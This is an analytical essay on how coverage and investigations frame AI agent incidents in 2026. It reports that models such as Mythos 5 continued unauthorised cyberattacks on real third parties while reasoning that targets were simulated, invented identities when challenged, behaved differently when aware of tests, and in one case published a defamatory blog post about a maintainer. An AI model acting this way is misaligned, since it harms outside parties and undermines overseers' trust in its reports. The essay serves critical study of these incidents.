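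The Tech Times UK headline *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) makes this a story about cruelty. "Mercy" suggests that the model thought about its victims and chose to harm them anyway. But when the models in the replays attacked, their chains of thought mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, there is no written sign that they considered it. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), in the trade publication SecurityWeek, has a better headline, although the institute says the July attack caused no real-world harm.

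Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion a model needs for its task shapes how it reads the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the answer that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the environment had to be artificial because the clock was set to 2026, which was the correct year. If the model were just poor at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the answer that the maintainer was real. Still, the researchers couldn't examine how Anthropic had trained the model, and they call their evidence for the cause indirect.

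Of seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in conditions where they also said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what models said and did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The replays also began in the middle of an attack, which probably made the results look worse. A separate set of 100 invented scenarios tested whether each model would choose to start attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, though in the replays both had often continued the attack already under way. The two tests differ in other ways too, but a model may well be more likely to continue an attack than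 to start one.

The reasons a model doesn't carry out an attack matter too, because a low attack rate is less reassuring if obstacles were all that stopped the model. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that such an attack was out of scope or harmful. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with one, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account.

### Four break-ins with different causes

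Anthropic's later reruns of its own incidents showed that the prompts were not the only influence on Claude's behaviour. The company kept the same prompts and got very different behaviour by changing other details. The prompts did play a part, since they did not say which systems were in scope. Some people had thought the incidents needed no such investigation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither Anthropic's hacks nor OpenAI's would have happened without prompting, and asks in its headline whether the affair was "real worry or marketing".

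Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports reruns for three of the four models involved. The table shows the most informative reruns.

| Model | What the investigators changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of runs instead of 11, but acted against it about as often as before (roughly 45 per cent) |
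| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live and not a replica | Never used its original route to publish the malicious package, but looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | Stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder had just arrived, and in 40 per cent if it had come three turns earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against the target in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 69 before |
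| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23 per cent of runs, almost always just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never acted |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty | Gave up in every run if its target had just gone offline, and in 40 per cent if it was already working out whether the internet was real |

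Opus 4.7 comes closest to having made an honest mistake. While attacking a fictional company, it found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that this company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it too. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified it as real, but evidence that the model lacked permission stopped most of the attacks. The model was still reckless, since it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When the investigators asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

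Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without any surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as real. So it could tell real systems from simulated ones, but after it had committed to a plan, it read almost everything as part of a simulation.

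The timing of the reminders in the table may explain why Mythos 5 seems more obedient here than in the institute's tests. Anthropic's most effective warnings were the last thing the model read before acting. The institute's clarifications were inside a long summary, after which the model could continue for up to 50 turns. If a reminder has much less effect after three turns, a fact buried in a summary may have very little. This is a problem for anyone who gives an agent its limits at the start of a long job.

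A reassuring anecdote can mislead people as easily as a frightening one. The most comforting story in July was about the internal research model, which broke into outside systems, recognised a real company's name and stopped without being told to. Anthropic's post that month, which Constellation Research quotes, called this "the behavior we most want to see", but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. When investigators later replayed the model from the moment it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original run was probably lucky.

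But this model also readily gave up when the investigators allowed it to, which is strong evidence that it didn't want to do damage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the fourth model, accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exercise going. It then broke into a third party's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise, though it never called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic hadn't examined this case in the same depth, but the model's repeated attempts to stop make it unlikely that it had an agenda of its own.

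Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. This counts against stories about plotting, but only for those cases. In the institute's incident, Mythos 5 invented identities and altered its earlier activity when someone challenged it, which was deceptive. Even in Anthropic's own incident, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told they were private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. The difference is small, but a model that does not hide its actions can still be less than candid about them.

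### Honest reasoning, test awareness and who does the judging

Replay tests depend less on the chain of thought than ordinary log-reading does, because investigators can compare what a model does without trusting the reasons it gives. Investigators still need the chain of thought to work out why a change had an effect. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they relied heavily on the chain of thought and that how to verify it is unclear, but say they couldn't have understood the incident without it.

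Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity. One of its tools translates this activity into ordinary sentences. At 19 per cent of the points where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. These descriptions are sometimes made up, and the company calls the results inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A headline writer could still easily present the 19 per cent figure as proof that the model knew the truth and lied.

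Models can also notice that a replay is artificial, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. If it suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of the institute's scenarios that its tools were returning made-up results, so its attack rate may be a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. But it was still breaking the rules of its task, and a model can also be wrong about being in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was when it said that real people were simulated. The institute advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation.

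Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 per cent of the institute's runs. Newer Claude models attacked far less but raised that possibility much more often, so the institute can't tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about the later Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, a judge model linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

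Even without such suspicions, the absolute numbers depend heavily on who builds the scenario. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, whereas in the institute's scenarios they tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. The two teams counted different things in different situations. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than these newer models, and that comparison is safer to repeat than either percentage. Neither team measured how often these models would attack anyone during ordinary office work.

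Both investigators also had a stake in the results. Anthropic was investigating its own product and used Claude models to grade much of the output, though it published harsher conclusions than its first account, which makes a whitewash less likely. The institute doesn't sell models, but its staff had given the agents internet access, and a report about the model's failings shifts attention away from that decision. It also used Opus 5, one of the models being tested, to run the simulations and classify the results.

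The two organisations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately. The institute is giving METR its transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic has agreed to let METR question its employees about confidential matters and examine its four incidents for at least eight weeks, whereas METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI.

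## What the wording does to blame and to fear

Critics of coverage that humanises AI are usually predicting how it will affect readers, and psychologists can test such predictions by giving two groups the same story in different words and comparing their answers. Freire and colleagues describe the main worry, that people who see an AI system as independent will blame it for a failure and let off the humans behind it. They quote the philosopher Adriana Placani's warning that anthropomorphism can "distort judgments of responsibility and trust", but they also call for controlled and long-term research into the effects of such wording.

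The prediction is plausible because grammar affects how people blame one another. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Critics expect a sentence like "the agent deleted the database" to work the same way, drawing blame to the AI and away from the company.

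### Experiments on blame

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this with an invented news story. A medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, several people are hospitalized, and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 participants, all students at the University of South Carolina, each read one version and then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

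The average ratings hardly differed. The AI scored 49.9 when it was the grammatical doer and 49.1 when it wasn't. The company scored 72.1 when the AI was the doer and 69.3 when it wasn't, so the company was rated slightly worse under the wording that was supposed to protect it.

The paper nevertheless reports that agentive wording lowered the company's responsibility. Petersen and Almor distrusted the averages, with some reason. The most common rating for the AI was 0, but other ratings clustered at 50 and 100, so the students probably disagreed about whether software can be responsible for anything. Petersen and Almor therefore used a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In this model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording made it the doer, and experienced students did not. If experience made no difference to the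 effect of the wording, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 3 times in 100.

The result for the company is harder to accept. In a model of this kind, the "main effect" of the wording applies to readers at one particular level of experience, not to the average reader. The direction of the effect is also doubtful. The published coefficients have the same signs for the company as for the AI, so if Petersen and Almor coded the wording the same way in both models, inexperienced students blamed the company more when the wording made the AI the doer, which would fit the averages. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, and this may have influenced readers more than the wording did.

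Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how seeing a mind in an AI affects whom people blame, whatever the grammar. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They then divided the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. This was only a correlation, so the other two studies manipulated how human the AI seemed.

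In the second study, some participants read about an AI distributing vaccines that was described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI more than people who read a plain description did. This time they rated each party separately, and they didn't blame the company any less. In the third study, participants again divided 100 per cent of the blame, and the company's share fell again when the AI was "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player. The evidence for that fall is weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.045. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which researchers don't usually count as significant.

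The method of measurement probably explains much of the difference. Participants divided a fixed total of blame, so giving the AI five more points meant taking five from somebody else. A smaller share for the company therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people would demand less of it. Joo also urges caution for this reason, and notes that the company received more blame than the AI throughout. The data come from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the study introduced the AI by its hobbies, which newspapers don't do when they report on agents.

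The largest of these experiments used more realistic wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. In the humanised version of one article, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms.

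Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | the wording makes no difference) / P(data | the wording makes a difference)

For the developer's responsibility, the Bayes factor was 6.36, meaning the answers were 6.36 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of roughly the size the researchers considered plausible. By convention, a figure above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of "no difference" at about 86 per cent (6.36 divided by 7.36). Bayes factors are useful here because an ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect but can't provide support for there being none.

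With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the AI's responsibility (7.32). The exception, a question about whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. This is the best evidence against the claim that humanising words shift blame, but it is weaker for language models, the systems that matter most here. In the texts about them, the figure for the AI's responsibility was 2.82, which is inconclusive. The figure for the developer's responsibility was 4.91, but it drops to 2.60 if the researchers assume that any effect would be half as large. The experiment therefore makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

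### Who chose the means

People's judgements change much more when the facts of a story change than when only the wording does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. When a user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 86.7 for blame and the AI 47.4. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI had decided to hack on its own, the user's rating fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7.

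In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, having decided that money would increase its influence over society. Participants gave it 73.2, about the same as when it had chosen a criminal way to reach an innocent goal. Adding a desire for power to the story of an incident may make it more frightening, but on this evidence it won't make readers blame the AI more. Participants judged a person more harshly than an AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack, the person scored 93.9.

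Another experiment in the series comes closest to testing whether people blame a developer less when its AI acts independently. It added a developer that had either ignored worrying results from safety tests or never run the tests. Mentioning the developer's failure lowered people's ratings of the user but left those of the AI about the same. Blame for the developer did not differ significantly between the story in which the user ordered the hacking and the one in which the AI chose it. The AI's independence did not obviously reduce the developer's blame, but the comparison is imperfect because the developer's failure also differed between the two stories.

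A more technical description can also make people blame the human user less. In the last experiment, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user hadn't ordered the hacking, the user's blame was 28.2, compared with 49.7 in the earlier experiment, where the story described a single AI. Critics of humanising language often recommend describing the components, and that may still be the right choice for accuracy.

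When people do blame a human, they may not blame the one critics have in mind. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described a bank employee whose team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, without specifying who had caused it. Across four studies, people held the employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. This seems to be because people thought the AI had less freedom to act. How much of a mind they saw in the AI didn't explain the result.

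If a writer reporting on the Kiro disruption insists that the agent was just a tool, readers may blame the engineer and not consider Amazon's role. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest operator takes the blame. Writers who want readers to consider the company's decisions have to describe them.

All these participants read at most a few texts and answered in the same session. None read real coverage of an agent incident, with "rogue" or "confesses" in the headline, or saw the same wording week after week. Hou and colleagues accept that a small effect could build up with repetition or matter across a large population. Critics of humanising language can fairly make that argument, but it remains an untested hypothesis.

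### Whether the wording makes AI seem more dangerous

Hou and colleagues also asked participants whether humans might lose control of AI. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of the wording making no difference. For language models alone it was 1.94, which is inconclusive. In an earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between fictional AI products. They found that, overall, humanised descriptions made people no more likely to trust a product.

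Openly alarming texts did change people's views. Ninety-seven of Hou and colleagues' participants read extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic article on how models could become insider threats. Their opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a real change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. The researchers compared this group's answers only with its own answers before reading. As a rough check, opinions of AI's impact rose slightly in all four other groups.

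The alarming texts had no clear effect on the fear of losing control, possibly because the questions changed. Before reading, participants considered fairly mild statements, for example that advanced AI may become harder to override. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among those who had read the alarming texts, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the others. So the texts may well have increased this fear, although Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison.

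A live event can have a similar effect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience chose to attend and started at 50 per cent, so it was hardly typical of the public.

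Alarm may lead people to describe AI in human terms, rather than the other way round. After reading the alarming texts, participants used more anthropomorphic language to describe a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is weak by the thresholds in their own paper.

In alarmed coverage, false or missing facts are probably a bigger problem than verbs normally used for people. An inflated count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face misinforms readers even if the journalist words it drily. "Rogue" and "escaped" are harder to classify because they humanise the agent and also make a claim about whether anyone was in control. The edited articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment mostly used milder words like "think", so the results don't show how "rogue" affects readers.

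### Why some risks frighten people more than others

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards more than the number of deaths would suggest. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as newness and how much control people had over them. In a 1987 summary, he reported that two factors explained most of the differences. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal. It scores high on the "unknown" factor if it is new, can't be observed and isn't well understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

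Slovic also argued that people judge an accident partly by what it signals about the future. A train crash can kill many people and change little, because people understand trains. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, but it damaged the whole nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that experts didn't have the technology under control.

AI agents have most of the qualities on Slovic's list. They are new, they work out of sight, and even their developers can't fully explain what they do. His work suggests that people would react strongly to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, whatever words reporters used and however little damage the agents did. Those reactions wouldn't necessarily be irrational, since a small accident can be good evidence about the risk of a larger one later. His work also suggests that "rogue" may affect readers more than "thinks" does,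 because it implies a loss of control, which is central to dread.

In 1988 Slovic, Roger Kasperson and others proposed a broader framework, the social amplification of risk. They described how news of a hazard passes through "stations", including scientists, companies, reporters, officials and friends. Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on. A risk seems larger when there is a lot of information about it, experts disagree in public, and the accounts are dramatic and evoke powerful symbols. The reaction can then spread well beyond the original victims, as customers leave a whole industry or governments regulate it.

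The Hugging Face story fits this description easily, with Patel's civilizations as the powerful symbol, but so would almost any story. If the public had ignored the incident, the framework would have explained that too, because the stations can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues gave smoking and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, as examples of serious risks that people underestimate. The framework helps us decide where to look for distortion, but we can't use it to measure how much there was.

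### What polls show about July 2026

Pollsters can tell whether opinion changed after the July incidents only if they asked the same question in the same words shortly before and shortly after. They rarely do this. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots and comparable figures over a long period are hard to find.

Comparing different pollsters' figures can be misleading. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71 per cent in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and an AP-NORC poll put it at 64 per cent in October (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Anyone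 who read these figures as a trend would conclude that the July break-ins made people less worried.

Some pollsters have repeated their own questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 and September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and Gallup (2026) compare results from about a year apart.

| Question to Americans | Earlier | Later |
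|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete, employed adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
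| Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Only the YouGov comparison clearly spans July 2026, and it starts three years earlier, so it can't show when the change happened. An earlier YouGov report found that concern about AI ending the human race was already growing after March 2025. The Quinnipiac figures also show worry increasing well before the break-ins.

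The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) could become the most useful starting point, because the centre interviews mostly the same people each time. Of the 1,320 adults in its summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in February or March. Interviewing ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack. If the centre asks these people the same questions again, it can measure how individuals changed their minds.

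Even a clear jump after July wouldn't prove that the coverage caused it. An accurate report of the incidents could worry a reasonable person, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the events from the effect of how journalists described them. People also had other reasons to worry. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) connects the rising concern among young adults to jobs. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) notes that its September poll followed warnings from industry figures.

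The political divide makes it less likely that this was a simple effect of media coverage. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by 1 point among conservatives. They may have followed different news, or reacted differently to the same news. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a study of political messages by the consultancy Engagious, offers one possible explanation. A message that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of catastrophe was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

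People can also believe in a danger without giving it much attention. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the incidents. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Runaway agents also may not be what worries people most. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

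To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers could give randomly chosen groups different real articles about the same incident and question them again weeks later. They would also need a group that read only a plain statement of the facts, so that they could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news itself.

### What reassuring accounts do

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user 37 points more, and the AI 26 points less, when the AI had followed an order than when it had chosen the crime itself. Readers of a dismissive account who wrongly believe that the agent "did what it was told" will probably shift blame in a similar way, from the agent to whoever gave the orders. In OpenAI's own tests that was OpenAI, so the company would look worse, but in the PocketOS case it was a customer, so readers would be more likely to blame the victim.

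Calm writing may reassure people a little even when it isn't about safety. The four groups in Hou and colleagues' experiment who read ordinary explanations of the technology ended up between 0.05 and 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society. Changes this small could be due to chance, and explaining how a language model works isn't the same as dismissing fears about it. A text that mocked people's fears might have a larger effect, or it might annoy them.

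Research on nuclear power suggests that reassurance is less effective than alarm. In a 1993 study, Slovic asked students how invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in the people running it. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. If the same is true of AI companies, a reassuring statement raises trust in a company only a little, and can lower it a good deal when the statement proves wrong, as much of Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins did.

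## What the wording does to incident records

Many researchers and officials who want to know how often AI agents cause trouble count the entries in incident databases, which are public or official collections of AI incidents. Two of the best-known databases get most of their material from news reports, so a reporter's choice of words can affect figures that other people later use as data.

### How two databases collect incidents

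The AI Incident Database takes its inspiration from aviation, where specialists investigate airliner crashes and publish what they find. But the database has no investigators and relies on what others have already published, mostly in the news and trade press. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it works. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and an editor reviews it. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and a submitter needs only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Editors group all reports of one event under a single number. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident.

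The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does a similar job almost automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that, since November 2024, the process has started with Event Registry, which groups news articles into events. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models work from Event Registry's summary of the press coverage, not from logs.

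The OECD accurately describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on the front page as an "automated media discourse monitor". In early December 2026 it held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Nine of the newest were dated 2 December, and five of those were warnings from public figures or authorities. One was about Elon Musk telling interviewers that AI might wipe out humanity, which the software classified as a hazard with the harm type "Physical (death)". Because the total includes interviews like this, it is not a count of the times AI has gone wrong.

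### What gets noticed and who gets named

Both collections miss whatever journalists pass over. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos) used a language model to sort the risks described in English-language articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, treated as one category, received the most coverage. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered that category most, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on criminals and other people misusing AI. If a database drew on only one of these groups, its picture of what AI does wrong would depend on which one.

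How researchers group risks also affects their results. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of 27 countries, gave environmental risks their own category, which ranked last of six. The two studies used different samples, but the grouping probably explains much of the difference in their results. Both samples end in October 2024, before agent incidents became regular news, and exclude most paywalled articles.

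More coverage of a type of incident doesn't necessarily mean that more such incidents happened. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of media attention and doesn't present that share as a rate of harm.

An entry in an incident database can badly misidentify the parties involved. In August 2026 the monitor added OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), about an agent that used fake personas to defend malicious code. The AI-generated description attributes the agent to "a British government lab". The details match the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which occurred while the institute was testing other organisations' models. The institute attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its tests to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone using the monitor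 to count incidents by developer would attribute this one to the British government and leave out Anthropic. According to the entry, the system also "caused harm by attempting" to introduce the code, although the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

An entry's title can introduce claims about intent. The monitor's entries have labels for things like the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but none for what the system was trying to do. The OECD's entry for the July attack is titled *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). Like that month's headlines, the title describes a single "rogue" agent, but METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack.

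Richards and colleagues found that naming a responsible party doesn't reliably produce a response, although critics of such titles often want the company named instead so that it has to answer for what happened. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for a response and for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. The sample was small and uneven, with responses tagged for only 48 incidents in the database.

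### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The case of the agent MJ Rathbun is better documented than most, but it still changed as people retold it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from the agent. The project required contributions to come from people. The agent's blog then accused him by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

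Shambaugh told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts. He wrote that an agent "of unknown ownership" had "autonomously" written and published the attack, but he couldn't have been sure it acted autonomously when nobody knew who owned it. His later posts repeat the sentence as an introduction, even though the last one contains a much more careful assessment.

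The press made the first serious error when Ars Technica ran a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Shambaugh suspected that an AI had made them up, and in his next post he wrote that the site's senior AI reporter had used AI to fabricate them. Ars Technica retracted the article and said in a notice, stored as AI Incident Database's *Report 6904* (2026), that it did not meet the site's standards. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent, which was sensible so soon after people had posed as bots on Moltbook.

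The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent mentioned other people's comments, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

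The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which shows that nobody had to trick the model into misbehaving. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that everything else was fair game.

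Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and writing seemed too fast for a person. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those hours, and might have invented the personality file. Even if the agent acted alone, Shambaugh couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had written the file's most combative lines, since the file included an invitation to edit it. The estimates are his alone, and he was the victim, but he sets out the evidence on each side.

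The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* includes very little of this. The editors deserve credit for using "alleged" and "reported" throughout. Four of the six reports they collected are Shambaugh's own posts, including the one about the operator, but their summary mentions neither the personality file nor the operator's account. It states that the operator was "not identified", which is still literally true.

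The editors also list two deployers, an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself. The database's guide defines a deployer as an organisation or individual responsible for the system in use, so this entry makes the agent responsible for deploying itself. The editors opened a second record, Incident 1392, for Ars Technica's invented quotations. This is reasonable because the quotations harmed him separately, but it means one rejected code change produced two incident records.

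### How a think tank counted 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, wanted a count that didn't depend on the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Users often post screenshots of conversations in which an AI has done something strange, and the researchers treated these as evidence.

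The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a chat, and used a word associated with either scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear. A fast language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, narrowed these to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the credibility of each remaining post's evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

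The search terms made this count depend on wording from the start. If someone wrote that a chatbot had lied about deleting their files, their account was more likely to be included than if they had described the same thing as a bug. The researchers later tried to correct for exaggeration by telling Claude to assume an ordinary error whenever it was unsure.

They tested the scoring on 52 posts using a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa:

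κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O / Σ(i − j)²E

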